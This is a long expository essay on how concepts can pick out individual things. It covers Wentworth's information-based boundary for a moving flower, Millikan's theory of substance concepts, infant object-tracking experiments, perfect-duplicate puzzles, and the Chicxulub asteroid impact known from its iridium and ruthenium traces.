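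The boundary marks out a region of space at each moment of the simulation. If the flower moves but the boundary stays where it was, the flower starts inside the boundary and ends up far away from it. The flower's cells keep roughly the same arrangement, so the arrangement at the start predicts the arrangement later, and the summary has to include it. If the boundary moves with the flower, the arrangement stays inside and the summary can omit it. Wentworth therefore proposes that the flower's true boundary is a local minimum of the information in the summary, so shifting the boundary slightly off the flower increases that information.

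Suppose, as a toy case, that 20 bits describe the visible details of the flower's surface and another 1,000 bits describe its internal structure. The two sets of bits are independent, and both last all day. Between morning and evening, a gardener carries the flower's pot across the garden.

If the boundary follows the flower, distant things share only the 20 surface bits with whatever is inside it. If the boundary stays put, the evening flower is one of the distant things, and it shares everything with the morning flower:

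$$I(X;Y)=20+1{,}000=1{,}020\text{ bits}.$$

A boundary that follows the flower but loses a tenth of its internal structure on the way needs about 120 bits. Including a little of the surrounding air adds no bits, because noise soon erases whatever the air has picked up. So in the toy case the criterion tracks the flower without fixing its outer edge exactly.

The minimum has to be local, because a boundary that grew to enclose the whole garden would leave nothing far away and need no bits. A boundary that followed every particle touching the flower could also need fewer bits than the flower's own, because even the surface details would never get out. Wentworth's remedy is to add the complexity of the boundary to the bits in the summary. If the summary takes 20 bits and describing the path of the pot takes 30, the flower's total is 50. Describing the paths of countless air molecules would take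 far more than the 20 bits it saved.

The criterion works for the cases in the table. Water around a dunked flower erases fine detail at least as well as air does, and a flower swollen for microscopy keeps its internal structure, only larger. Once the flower has rotted away, later events are roughly independent of it, so the boundary can end there.

### Structure that lasts from day to day

The chunks are the flower's states in the morning and the evening. One can recover all 1,020 bits that make this the same flower from either state, so the bits are redundant over time. Given those bits, the two states are independent, which makes the bits a natural latent across the two moments, even though distant observers can recover only 20 of them.

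People can use the concept without knowing the hidden part. Wentworth observes that they only have to believe the flower has some internal structure that lasts. Someone who has never looked closely at a flower's veins still expects them to branch today much as they did yesterday.

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, proposed a related test for biology. They define individuals as groupings that carry information from their past into their future. Individuality can come in degrees, and individuals can contain other individuals. In the toy case, a region that follows the flower carries 1,020 bits from morning to evening, while a region that stays put carries none because it contains only air by evening. Krakauer and colleagues measure the information that lasts inside a grouping, whereas Wentworth measures the information that reaches distant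 things, but here both approaches favour following the flower.

Real flowers also rebuild their internal structure as they grow. Suppose a flower replaces 100 of its 1,000 internal bits each day, in a fixed rotation. Neighbouring days then share 900 bits, days five apart share 500, and days ten apart share none. No part of the internal structure can be recovered from every day of the flower's life, so strong redundancy fails. The fixed geometry that works for a chair or the Moon therefore doesn't work here.

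Weak redundancy and the boundary criterion both still hold even if every original bit disappears, as long as the changes are gradual. Each bit lasts ten days, so anyone who ignores a single day can recover its bits from the days around it, except for a few at the very beginning and end. The latent is then the whole history of the flower's structure rather than any one arrangement. If a boundary stops following the flower on any day, the regions inside and outside it share 900 of the flower's internal bits, so the boundary criterion rules it out.

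### Does the concept rest on recurring patterns after all?

One reader of *Pointing to a Flower* thought that human brains probably use something close to clustering and can also combine known patterns. Someone who knows about rubber and wine glasses would recognise a rubber wine glass at once, despite never having seen one. If strange objects are combinations of familiar patterns, the redundancy behind a concept of one thing could come from kinds with many instances.

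Wentworth replied that clustering would discover lasting internal structure. Observations of a flower keep showing the same pattern, and a good explanation is that something in the flower stays the same. This narrows the disagreement, since a thousand glimpses of one flower also form a recurring pattern. But the two ideas still differ. The reader pointed out that "grammar", "running" and "cold" name recurring patterns without naming physical objects, and Wentworth agreed that the flower approach doesn't cover such words. Combining patterns also doesn't pick out an individual. For example, "rubber wine glass" is another kind, and two rubber wine glasses could sit on the same shelf.

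Huntley-Fenner and colleagues (2002) discuss infants' apparent ability to follow a particular object through time and behind obstacles, treating it as "the same one" rather than merely one of the same sort. Many researchers think infants do this with "object files", the mental representations that adults use to track moving things. This ability supports Wentworth's case against relying on clustering alone. It supports the boundary criterion less strongly, because an infant could follow an unbroken path without assuming anything about the object's internal structure.

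Another reader suggested that existing software nearly solved the problem, because some commercial systems track people by their history and continuity as well as their appearance, and so can tell twins apart. Wentworth answered that an ordinary image classifier doesn't represent two identical-looking flowers as different flowers, and that a trained network could also fail if the programmers replaced the simulation's classical physics with quantum physics, whereas the boundary criterion would stay the same. This is a good reply to the proposal to use image recognition, but the twins example shows that tracking continuity can distinguish things that look identical without any knowledge of what is inside them.

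### Petals, halves and cubic metres of air

The criterion picks out many objects besides the flower. A petal has its own lasting structure, so a boundary that follows one petal should be another local minimum. Wentworth considers this correct, because people also think of petals as objects, and the initial boundary shows which object the user means. That boundary can be slightly wrong, since the program can move it to the nearest minimum.

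Some phrases pick out a region that nobody can follow as an object. "This cubic metre of air" is clear enough when someone says it, but five minutes later it could mean the same place, the same molecules, or wherever the wind has carried the original volume. None of these options stands out because, in the toy case, air has no lasting internal structure that a badly placed boundary would leave out.

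Wentworth's other example, "the north half of the flower", is less clear-cut. If the 1,000 internal bits are all independent, a boundary that follows the cells on the north side leaves none of their detail outside, so it does as well as a boundary around a petal. Detail that the two halves share could rule it out. Suppose 50 bits describe veins that cross the dividing line. Both halves contain those bits, so the summary for the north half has to include them, and moving the line to where fewer veins cross makes the summary shorter. A petal usually joins the flower at a narrow base, so its boundary cuts through much less.

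A reader also objected that "the flower except for one particular cell" should count as an object. Wentworth accepted this, replying that people wouldn't normally think of such a thing but could keep track of it if asked. They could also keep track of the cells in the north half if someone marked them, so being able to keep track of a thing can't be enough to explain why people have a word for it.

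According to Wentworth, the choice of words depends on which distant things people care about, and that changes over time. A culture might have a word for the north half of a flower if that half got more sun and so gave useful information about the surroundings. One can follow the seat of a one-piece plastic chair because its position is fixed relative to the chair, but if the chair changed shape dramatically, there might be no good answer to which part was the seat. So the theory limits which objects are available, and people choose which of them to name based on their interests.

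Sometimes more than one boundary fits the same starting point. If a bacterium divides, or someone builds a second ship from the planks discarded in repairing the first, there may be several local minima. Wentworth doesn't regard this as a failure, because people also find it unclear which bacterium or ship is the original.

### A world without noise

The bit counts so far assume that someone is uncertain about the flower. In a deterministic world, an observer who knew the position and velocity of every molecule would have no uncertainty, so every entropy would be zero and every boundary would need zero bits. Wentworth thought that even this observer should be able to use the concept of a flower.

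The suggested solution is to consider what would happen if someone changed the flower. *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* had already set conditions under which a summary is enough to predict the effects of such interventions. Suppose someone rearranges the flower's cells in the morning. If the boundary stays put, the evening flower is outside it and its cells are rearranged too, so the summary must include the arrangement. If the boundary follows the flower, the change makes little noticeable difference to anything outside. Tiny changes eventually spread in a chaotic world, but Wentworth expects their effects to look like noise, and admits this part of the argument is "hand-wavy".

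Interventions also help when the flower's internal structure doesn't stay hidden. Wentworth considers whether microwaves might carry fine detail out of the flower, and replies that we can count them as nearby until they hit something else, where noise will usually destroy the detail. A scanner that records the detail is an exception. If it stores all 1,000 internal bits far away, a boundary that follows the flower and one that stays put both need 1,020 bits, so the toy criterion favors neither. But if someone alters the flower after the scan, the alteration appears in the evening flower and not in the stored scan. The boundary that stays put then needs extra information, so the criterion again favors the one that follows the flower.

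In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) developed a precise theory of this general sort for cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update by the same fixed rule. To find what a region turns into, one replaces its contents with another pattern, runs the rule forward, and looks for a later region from which the replacement can be recovered. Recovery must be accurate to within a few bits for at least three-quarters of possible replacements. The later region must also be connected, nearly as small as possible, and findable with a short program.

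The last requirement serves the same purpose as Wentworth's penalty for complicated boundaries. Without it, one could assemble a "descendant" from any scattered cells that received some of the information. Specifying 100 scattered cells out of 10,000 takes about 800 bits, so a limit of a few bits excludes almost all such collections.

To follow an individual over time, Doubrovinski also requires each state to determine the next, and the next to determine it, to within a few bits. An individual can therefore eventually replace all its contents, as the flower does in ten days. The theory includes a proof that observation alone isn't enough to follow an individual, because two rules can produce exactly the same history and yet differ in whether a change in one region would reach another. Knowing which changes make some difference isn't enough either. In one example, a moving pattern carries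 changes forward intact, while in a second, every change affects the same places as in the first, but cells that hold eight bits pass on only one.

### What has been tested

Doubrovinski's theory makes parts of the flower problem precise, but it uses a different criterion and doesn't yet pick out anything like a flower. Out of all possible regions, it picks out those that stand out because changes in their immediate surroundings barely affect them. Under the rule that Doubrovinski analyses in most detail, no region stands out from others of the same shape. A region would probably need a membrane that repairs itself after damage to stand out, and constructing a rule under which the theory provably selects the regions inside such membranes remains an open problem.

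*Pointing to a Flower* doesn't fully formalise its criterion. One gap is that mutual information covers many ways the garden might develop, whereas the boundary is a particular region of space and time. If the wind is equally likely to blow the flower left or right, a boundary fixed in advance must either miss the flower half the time or be large enough to cover both places. A full version would need a rule that finds the flower however the garden develops.

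Wentworth suggested testing the idea on a wave, because simulating a flower molecule by molecule would take an enormous amount of computation. A wave moves, the particles that make it up change, its shape may change, and there may or may not be similar waves nearby. Nobody appears to have published the result of such a test. Wentworth's slides for a talk also titled *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* use billiards, electronics and a pencil as examples, but not a wave.

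A smooth wave might not be a very good test anyway. A few numbers such as its height, width and speed describe it almost completely, so it has little internal structure. If 20 bits describe the wave and all of them leave traces elsewhere, a boundary that follows it and one that stays put both need 20 bits. A long, irregular train of waves that kept its pattern would be a better test, because it could carry hundreds of bits that distant things didn't reveal.

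The closest experiment is by Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, make the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. Beck and Ramstead let the blanket move and change its material. A system has an enormous number of possible blankets, so they prefer the ones that give the simplest description of the whole system's behaviour. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* criticises other work for mistaking this statistical tool for a physical boundary. Beck and Ramstead claim only that good labels help with prediction and compression.

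One of their simulations models a flame burning along a fuse. The algorithm received the temperature, fuel and oxidiser levels at 200 points along the fuse, in 200 different runs, without being told where the flame was. In the most common solution, it labelled the flame as an object, with a boundary at the front and back of the burning zone, and the object disappeared when the flame went out. Sometimes it labelled the burned part of the fuse instead, although the flame scored better on the algorithm's own measure of fit. So an algorithm can find and follow a moving object whose material constantly changes, but this one used a different criterion from Wentworth's and did not start with a boundary supplied by a user.

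Beck and Ramstead also tried the method on simulated particles that assemble themselves into something like a cell. The cell's membrane grows rotating, whip-like structures and its nucleus tightens, much as a flower changes when it blooms. The algorithm labelled the early and late membranes as different objects, and did the same with the loose and tight nucleus. That is the wrong answer for Wentworth's purposes, which require recognising a bud and the open bloom as the same flower.

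## A particular person, and a perfect copy

People keep track of one another through growth and ageing much as they keep track of a flower, but they also get to know each other. Someone who has met a woman a few hundred times can recognise her from a cough in the next room and guess how she will take bad news. Although she is only one person, the theory can treat those hundreds of encounters much as it treats a large number of dogs.

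### Two latents for one person

Wentworth and Lorell describe two latents for dogs, one for whether a particular animal is a dog and one for what dogs are generally like. Any well-separated cluster of similar things has two corresponding latents. If the cluster is made up of encounters with one woman, the first is whether a particular encounter is with her, and the second is what she is like.

For the first latent, the chunks are the features of a single encounter: her face, her voice, her walk, and what she remembers of last week's conversation. Suppose someone knows 1,000 people, each equally likely to be at the door. Identifying the visitor takes $\log_2 1{,}000\approx 10$ bits. A clear look at the face supplies nearly all of them, and so does a minute's talk, so the visitor can still be identified without any single feature. Mediation holds only approximately. A heavy cold reddens her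 nose and roughens her voice, so even for someone who knows who she is, her nose gives some information about her voice. For mediation to hold exactly, the latent would have to include the cold.

For the second latent, the chunks are groups of encounters. One encounter is enough to learn the colour of her eyes, but not her temperament, because she may be having a bad day. Suppose she is cheerful four times out of five. If we split 100 encounters at random into two groups of 50, the estimate of that rate from each group has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/50}\approx0.06$, so the two estimates nearly agree. The split has to be random because a bad week would affect every encounter that week.

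This looks circular, because what she is like determines which encounters belong in the cluster, and those encounters determine what she is like. Ordinary clustering algorithms have the same problem. They guess what each cluster is like, sort the data by that guess, use the result to improve the guess, and repeat. They can settle on different answers, but usually only a few.

Wentworth and Lorell tested how closely two clusterings agree by running one algorithm twice, from different starting points, on four measurements of each of about 150 iris flowers. In each run, a flower's group label had an entropy of 1.57 bits, and ignoring any one measurement lost at most 0.18 bits of that. Given one run's label, only 0.22 bits of uncertainty remained about the other's, so the two runs had found nearly the same groups. Encounters with different people should usually separate more clearly than irises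 do, because most people's faces and voices differ a good deal, though identical twins are an exception.

### Millikan's common structure

The philosopher Ruth Millikan had already argued that concepts of individuals and of kinds work in the same way. In *A common structure for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds* (1998), she groups together individuals such as Mama, stuffs such as milk, and real kinds such as mice, and calls them all "substances". A substance, in her sense, is anything about which one can learn something at one encounter that will apply at others, provided there is a reason why it applies. Only some of what one learns carries over:

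| Substance | Carries over to the next encounter | Doesn't carry over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cats | they eat fish | this one is black |
| Ice | it is slippery | this piece is a cube |
| Xavier | he knows Greek | he is asleep |

Xavier is much the same today as yesterday because today's Xavier developed out of yesterday's, whereas dogs are alike partly because they inherit copies of the same genes. Some biologists regard a whole species as one scattered individual. By contrast, two-inch malleable objects have nothing in common beyond being malleable and two inches long.

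The information that carries over, in Millikan's sense, is the information that is redundant across encounters. Her requirement that it carry over for a reason also has a counterpart in the theory. Redundancy depends on how probable observations are, so it needs a connection that one can expect to hold next time, which a chance resemblance between two strangers doesn't provide.

However, Millikan thinks a concept is the ability to recognise the same thing again and to store what one learns about it in the same place, rather than the information that carries over. People can exercise this ability by quite different means. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had many of the same concepts as people who could see and hear. Shea's *Commentary on Ruth Millikan's 'Unicepts'* draws the same lesson from Millikan's later work, that two people can think of the same thing in very different ways.

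The ability can also fail. When Millikan's mother was three, her father came home without his beard and she insisted that he was Uncle Albert. Millikan denies that "Uncle Albert" therefore meant both men to her mother. On her account, a concept is of whatever the thinker has been tracking and gathering information about, even if the thinker sometimes applies it to something else.

She also explains how one encounter can serve two concepts. A student who dissects a frog called Kermit may be learning about Kermit or about frogs, depending on whether the student later applies the lesson only to Kermit or to other frogs as well. The theory would describe this as a choice of chunks, since encounters with Kermit share facts that encounters with frogs in general don't.

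### One Mama and many mice

Paul Bloom, a psychologist, objected in a commentary on the article that individuals and kinds need different treatment, because an unbroken path through space and time is essential for identifying an individual but irrelevant for identifying its kind. A mouse in the car doesn't rule out another in the bathroom, but if Mama has just driven away, the woman in the bathroom must be somebody else. Animals also need to track individuals. A duckling has to follow its own mother and not another duck that looks just like her, and a predator that kept switching between members of a herd would tire before any of them did.

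*With Enemies Like These, I Don't Need Friends*, Millikan's reply to her critics, accepts these differences. A way of tracking cats lets a child apply what it learns from one cat to another, while a way of tracking Tabby doesn't. She claims that both concepts combine a way of recognising a thing with a grasp of what will stay the same about it, and that this is the most important fact about them because it explains what they are for. The reply preserves this common structure by making it very general. It doesn't rebut Bloom's point about paths, on which the case of exact copies depends.

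Other critics doubted that people judge sameness with a single ability. Pascal Boyer suggested that people have separate systems for faces, animals and tools, each with its own test of sameness. In one study he cites, preschool children considered an object whose parts had all been replaced one by one. Many thought it was still the same object if it seemed to be alive, but not if it was an artefact. Millikan agreed that children may be born with several such systems. *Explanatory force, antidescriptionism, and the common structure of substance concepts* (1998) objected that the common structure she proposed doesn't hold for older children and adults, and doesn't explain why people find some members of a kind more typical than others. Millikan answered that typicality may arise because some of what people learn about a kind is more reliable than the rest.

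Jaap van Brakel asked why "white" shouldn't count as a substance too. Millikan had written that there was nothing to learn about white things, but she conceded that they get dirty easily and stay cool in sunlight. This made being a substance a matter of degree, so her account, like the redundancy criterion, admits far more candidates than people have words for.

Xu, Tenenbaum and Sorrentino raised the hardest question about singular concepts. If a concept can be of one thing even when the thinker sometimes applies it to another, how can anyone tell which thing it is of? Millikan compared this to asking whether someone really remembers an event or only seems to. Both questions have an answer, but it depends on what happened in the past. If a person has unknowingly met a pair of twins and taken them for one woman, their concept is of neither twin in particular. Millikan saw no reason why the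 person would need a list of each twin's features to sort out the confusion.

### How infants count objects

Experiments on infants bear on whether features or paths come first. In Xu and Carey's *Infants' Metaphysics* (1996), infants saw a toy duck come out from one side of a screen and go back, and then a ball do the same on the other side. They never saw both at once. The screen then dropped to reveal either both toys or only one. Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect, so how long they looked showed how many toys they thought were there.

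Twelve-month-olds expected two toys. Ten-month-olds showed no surprise at finding only one, even though this meant that a yellow rubber duck and a white foam ball had apparently been the same object. The ten-month-olds did expect two if they had first seen both toys at once, one on each side of the screen. So they could keep two objects in mind, but seemed not to use differences in appearance to work out that there were two.

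Much younger infants can do this from paths alone. *Infants' ability to use object kind information for object individuation* (Xu and colleagues, 1999) describes a version with two screens. An object emerges from behind the left screen and returns, then an identical one emerges from behind the right screen, and nothing crosses the gap between them. Four-month-olds infer that there are two objects. In another experiment, which Bloom cites against Millikan, infants saw a screen hide a Mickey Mouse doll and a hand then put an identical doll behind it. They were surprised to find one doll or three, but not two.

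Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998) later questioned what the failure at ten months showed. In *Object Individuation in Infancy*, they argued that the task was hard because infants had to compare two separate events, one with the screen and one without it, and that checking a single continuous event for consistency should be easier. Lin and colleagues (2024) list several results from this simpler kind of task. For example, young infants notice if a large ball goes behind a screen and a small one comes out, provided the screen is too narrow to hide both. But Lin and colleagues add that infants who know a feature matters in an event may still fail to use it to tell how many objects are present.

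Cacchione, Schaub and Rakoczy (2013) point out another difficulty. Twelve-month-olds use a difference in shape when it separates two kinds of thing, such as a cup and a ball, but not when it separates two cups. This might mean that they are thinking about kinds, or only that a cup and a ball differ in more ways than two cups do.

These challenges concern when infants begin to use features and don't undermine the finding that infants distinguish two objects that look the same by where the objects have been. Adults also give paths priority over features in many circumstances. Van de Walle, Carey and Prevor (2000) observe in *Bases for Object Individuation in Infancy* that people who see a toy robot fold itself into another shape take it to be one thing throughout.

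### Two exact copies

The philosopher Max Black invented the best-known case of perfect duplicates in *The Identity of Indiscernibles* (1952). He imagined a universe containing only two spheres of pure iron, each a mile across and at the same temperature. Their relations match too, so if one is two miles from an iron sphere, the other is as well. Black used the example against the principle that two different things must differ in some property, since the spheres share every property but are still two things.

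In *Children Prefer Certain Individuals over Perfect Duplicates*, Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom (2008) showed children aged three to six a machine with two boxes that appeared to copy anything placed inside. It was a conjuring trick, with the "copy" supplied in secret. Each child could then keep the original or take the copy. Children were less willing to accept a copy of an attachment object, such as the blanket they slept with, than a copy of an ordinary favourite toy. Some wouldn't let the attachment object go into the machine at all.

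A child might suspect that a copied blanket would smell wrong, so this result alone doesn't prove that children care about the individual apart from its properties. A second experiment makes such a suspicion a less likely explanation. Children often valued an object more than its copy when told it had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II, but showed no such preference when the object was valuable for another reason. They had no previous experience of the Queen's belongings to compare with the copy, and the two conditions differed in what they believed about the object's past.

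### The value of a quantity and the thing that has it

Now suppose a machine makes a perfect copy of a woman, memories included, and a coin toss decides which of the two a visitor meets. Let $L$ be which one it is and $X$ be all her own features. The features are equally probable whether she is the original or the copy, so

$$I(L;X)=0\quad\text{and}\quad H(L\mid X)=1\text{ bit}.$$

Checking more features doesn't help the visitor tell the two women apart. Information about what the person is like is perfectly redundant across the pair, since either woman provides all of it. A visitor who judges by face, voice and memories will conclude that each woman is that person.

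Recovering a latent means finding the value of some quantity. If two pans of water are both at 80°C, someone who knows only the temperature can't tell which pan it belongs to. A singular concept has to pick out one particular thing, but even a complete list of values may fit two things equally well.

The theorem about translating between Alice's and Bob's latents doesn't close this gap. Alice might have met only the original and Bob only the copy, without either knowing there are two. Their latents for what the woman is like match exactly, so each can predict what the other will report about her tastes and temper. But if Alice says "she is in Paris" while Bob is having lunch with the copy in Rome, Bob will disagree, even though they are talking about different women. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob are already discussing the same chunks. Anyone who labels the chunks "encounters with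 the original" has already picked out the woman before applying the theorem.

Wentworth and Lorell met a related problem when they modelled a moving teacup. The cup's shape, like a chair's, is a natural latent over time. But when the scene contains several rigid objects, the latent becomes one large variable describing all their shapes together, whereas people think of each object separately. They list this as a flaw in the model that still needs fixing. For two identical cups, the large variable would record that there were two cups of a certain shape, but it wouldn't provide a concept of either cup individually.

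Philosophers call a thought about one particular thing a singular thought. Openshaw, in *Thinking about Many*, explains the idea with a cat called Tibbles, who happens to be the first ginger cat born in 2020. Alice is playing with him and thinks "that is a male". Ben has never seen him, but thinks that the first ginger cat born in 2020, whichever it is, is male, because about three-quarters of ginger cats are. If Tibbles had never existed, some other cat would have been first, and Ben's belief would probably still have been true, whereas no other cat could have made Alice's thought true. Natural latents resemble Ben's thought because they describe something without depending on which thing fits the description.

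Reference doesn't have to be infinitely precise, though. Sandgren (2022), in *Thought and Talk in a Generous World*, considers a cat with 1,001 hairs. On some views of what exists, there is an object made of all of the cat except its first hair, another made of all of it except the second, and so on, and each has a good claim to be the cat. No one's intentions are precise enough to pick out just one of them. Openshaw proposes that a single thought can be about many such objects at once. Sandgren questions whether thinking about a particular cat requires picking out one of these objects.

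The redundancy criterion handles this puzzle well. Leaving out a hair barely changes what one can recover about the cat, so the criterion doesn't distinguish the 1,001 objects, and neither do people. It also doesn't distinguish a cat from its exact duplicate across the room, whereas people do.

### Location and history

A defender can reply that the two women differ in where they are and where they have been, and that many records preserve these differences. The original walked into the machine at noon, witnesses saw her, a camera filmed her, and the copy first appeared in the other box. If location and history count as properties, then information about which woman is the original is redundant, because both the witnesses and the film carry it.

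This works for most real cases. People tell identical twins apart by remembering which one went upstairs, and the infants kept count of the two Mickey Mouse dolls in much the same way. It also works for the Queen's belongings, which have a recorded history even if their shape is ordinary.

The reply fails for Black's spheres, where there are no witnesses and each sphere's history mirrors the other's. But that case is only a weak objection to the criterion. When one speaker in Black's dialogue wants to name one of the spheres, the other asks which one he means, and he cannot answer. If nobody can form a concept of one sphere rather than the other, the theory has no shared concept to explain.

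A wedding ring is a harder case. Suppose its owner drops it into a bag with an exact duplicate and shakes the bag in the dark, and that no readable trace of which ring was hers remains anywhere. She and everyone watching knew which ring was hers before the shaking, and afterwards they have one bit of uncertainty. She still believes that one of the rings is hers, and other people understand what she has lost.

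Her concept began while there were records, so it is a less clear counterexample than a concept that nobody could have formed from redundant information. The defender can also point out that it is still on record that a certain ring was on her finger at noon. But no record now links that ring to one of the two in the bag. The owner assumes there is such a link because she assumes that rings persist along unbroken paths. So her concept relies on redundant information about the ring at noon, and on an assumption about persistence after that.

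Records of location also need a reference point. A perfect duplicate of the whole solar system, very far away, would contain the same witnesses, the same films and a woman with the same history, all in the same relative places. A person here who thinks of her grandmother is thinking of the one here, although everything she could look up within the solar system would be equally true of the duplicate. Millikan's account gives the natural answer that the thought is about the woman here because she caused it. But this causal connection between the thinker and her grandmother isn't among the grandmother's recorded properties.

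### Scratches and moles

Another reply is that perfect duplicates don't occur. Two cups from the same production line have different scratches, and identical twins have different moles. If a cup's scratches carry 40 bits of information, the chance that another cup matches them all is one in $2^{40}$, or about one in a trillion. These details last from one day to the next, so they are redundant over time, like the hidden structure of a flower.

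This explains how an expert could identify the original, but people can have a concept of a particular cup before they notice any of its scratches, just by keeping track of it. The infants who expected two identical dolls had presumably found no tiny difference between them, and a difference that no one knows about can't guide the concept.

Scratches can also change. Suppose someone polishes the original cup and engraves its old scratches on the copy. If the scratches made a cup the original, the copy would now be the original. But the owner would say that someone had damaged her cup and forged another. She uses the scratches as evidence of which cup is hers, and stops trusting them once she knows what happened. So the reply about fine structure depends on the reply about history.

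Small enough things have no fine structure to distinguish them. All electrons have the same mass and charge, and in quantum mechanics, exchanging two electrons doesn't even produce a different physical state. If a singular concept always needed a distinguishing feature, nobody could have a concept of one particular electron except through its place or its history.

### Caring about one particle

Martín Soto raised a case of this kind with Wentworth, using a gas. Pressure seems a natural concept to people, who care about large-scale patterns. Soto asked whether it would still be natural to a mind that cared only about the exact position of one particle.

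Wentworth answered that it would. Collisions soon scramble a gas, so without extraordinarily precise measurements, nobody can predict a particle's position much later better than they could from the gas's pressure, temperature and volume. Those three quantities summarise everything in the gas's earlier state that helps to predict its later state, including the particle's position. If the mind cared about something even less predictable, such as one of the finer digits of that position, no concept would help at all.

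Soto wasn't satisfied, because pressure gives practically no information about where one particle is. In a litre of well-mixed gas, finding which of 1,000 cubic-centimetre cells contains the particle takes about 10 bits, whatever the pressure. Wentworth replied that minds can't choose which large-scale quantities to track. Their observations limit what they can distinguish, and they can only decide how much of that to discard. He accepted Soto's conclusion that natural concepts therefore depend on an observer's senses, and that an observer with different senses might have different concepts.

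Soto then asked whether concepts also depend on goals, because he worried that an AI might develop a strange goal and concepts to match. Wentworth expected goals to make less difference for any mind with general intelligence. Such a mind often doesn't learn what it needs to achieve until late, like someone playing a game without knowing how to win, so it has reason to track many useful concepts and be ready to pick up others as needed. He thought people could understand even a goal about particular molecules once they paid attention to it.

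These answers work well for prediction. A mind that cared about one particle would need concepts such as volume to estimate where the particle might be, and minds that cared about other things would probably have those concepts too. But the first mind would also need a concept of the particle itself. Another participant in the discussion similarly objected that a mind may use natural concepts to pursue its goal and still need other concepts to describe the goal.

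A person is much easier to follow than a particle in a gas, so somebody who cares about one person can usually keep track of her and draw on plenty of records. But caring about a particular person still differs from predicting what she will do, just as it does with a particle. A father who won't exchange his daughter for a perfect copy cares about her in particular, even though everything he knows about what she is like would predict the copy's behaviour equally well, and he could learn more about her by observing either child.

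## An asteroid impact known from its traces

Unlike a person, an event can't be observed again once it is over, so people can learn about it only from records such as rock layers, documents and memories. The asteroid impact at the end of the Cretaceous period, 66 million years ago, is a good test case because it left records worldwide and no human saw it. About three-quarters of all species died out at the same time, including every dinosaur except the birds.

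### Iridium in three countries

The Earth's crust contains very little iridium, because most of this heavy metal sank deep into the planet as it formed. Many meteorites contain thousands of times more, and their dust settles on the Earth at a slow, steady rate. Near Gubbio in Italy, a layer of clay about a centimetre thick separates the last limestone of the Cretaceous from the first limestone of the next period. The geologist Walter Alvarez wanted to know how long the clay took to form. His father Luis, a physicist, suggested estimating the time from the amount of iridium in it.

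The clay contained far too much iridium for that. In *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction*, Alvarez and colleagues (1980) reported that the level rose from about 0.3 parts per billion in the limestone below to 9.1 in the clay, while the other 27 elements they measured rose and fell more or less together. Two older clay layers from a nearby gorge had no detectable iridium, so clay isn't always rich in it. To check whether the rise was confined to Italy, they analysed rocks of the same age from a sea cliff in Denmark, where iridium rose about 160-fold, and from New Zealand, where it rose about 20-fold.

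They also tested whether a nearby exploding star could have supplied the iridium. Such a star should have produced plutonium-244 as well, but they found none, even though their method could have detected a tenth of the expected amount. The two stable forms of iridium also occurred in the proportions usual for the solar system. Both findings fitted an asteroid better than an exploding star.

The iridium also gives a rough size for the asteroid. Alvarez and colleagues multiplied the iridium under each square centimetre at Gubbio by the Earth's surface area, then divided by the concentration of iridium in a typical meteorite. For lack of a better number, they assumed that 22 per cent of the material spread around the world, as in the eruption of Krakatoa in 1883. This gives a diameter of 6.6 km. But the Danish clay has about ten times as much iridium, which implies ten times the mass and a diameter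 $\sqrt[3]{10}\approx2.15$ times as large, or 14 km. They also made estimates from the thickness of the clay and from how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and settled on 10 km, give or take 4.

### From the layer to the crater

The iridium could also have come from volcanoes, which bring up material from below the crust, where there is more iridium, and there were enormous eruptions in India at around the same time. Cleland (2011), in *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science*, says that most geologists were convinced of an impact when researchers found quartz grains with a criss-cross pattern of fractures in the same layer at sites around the world. Only enormous pressure fractures quartz in this way, and at the time people knew of such grains only from meteorite craters and the sites of nuclear explosions.

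According to Texas Monthly's *Cretaceous Crash*, evidence from near Waco, Texas, and blobs of glass from Haiti showed that the asteroid had landed somewhere between North and South America. A journalist then told the researchers about a buried structure that the geophysicist Glen Penfield had noticed years earlier in Yucatán, Mexico. They tracked down an overlooked rock sample from a well there, and it contained the fractured quartz. *Chicxulub crater* (1991) reported that rocks from the structure also matched the chemistry of the scattered glass. The crater is roughly 200 km across and lies about a kilometre underground.

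Cleland argues that the crater was never the decisive evidence. The asteroid was more likely to land in the sea than on land, and sea-floor movement would almost certainly have destroyed a crater there by now. Geologists who already accepted the impact because of the iridium and quartz were pleasantly surprised that there was a crater to find.

### Facts from one site and facts from several

The obvious chunks for the redundancy criterion are the places where the layer survives. One can learn some facts about the impact from any of them, such as the type of asteroid. Isotopes of the metal ruthenium, which are atoms with different masses, occur in slightly different proportions in different classes of meteorite. Fischer-Gödde, Tusch and colleagues (2024), in *Ruthenium isotopes show the Chicxulub impactor was a carbonaceous-type asteroid*, found the same proportions in samples from Denmark,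 Italy and Spain. The proportions match those of carbonaceous asteroids, which formed beyond the orbit of Jupiter. Rocks from five other impacts, between 36 and 470 million years old, had proportions more like those of asteroids that formed nearer the Sun.

The samples contain quite different amounts of asteroid, from 0.8 per cent in Italy to 6.6 per cent in Denmark. This hardly affects the result, because the Earth's crust has only 0.34 parts per billion of ruthenium and an average carbonaceous meteorite has 838. Even in the Italian sample, the asteroid supplies

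$$\frac{0.008\times838}{0.008\times838+0.992\times0.34}\approx95\%$$

of the ruthenium. The asteroid's class is therefore strongly redundant across the sites, whereas the amount of asteroid in the clay is a separate fact about each site.

*A new isotopic clue reveals the origin of the asteroid* (2026), from the Paris geophysics institute IPGP, describes nickel isotope measurements on clay from the same three countries. The results narrow the class further, pointing to CO meteorites, a carbonaceous type with relatively little water and sulphur.

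Other facts can be established only from several sites. Someone with only the Italian clay couldn't tell whether the dust had spread worldwide, and would probably underestimate the asteroid's size. Finding where it landed requires sites at different distances. According to *Unraveling the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary event across the Gulf of Mexico*, the layer is a thin double band far from the crater but much thicker around the Gulf, where it includes debris from tsunamis. The impact disturbed many of the nearby rocks and left gaps in what should have been the best record of the order of events.

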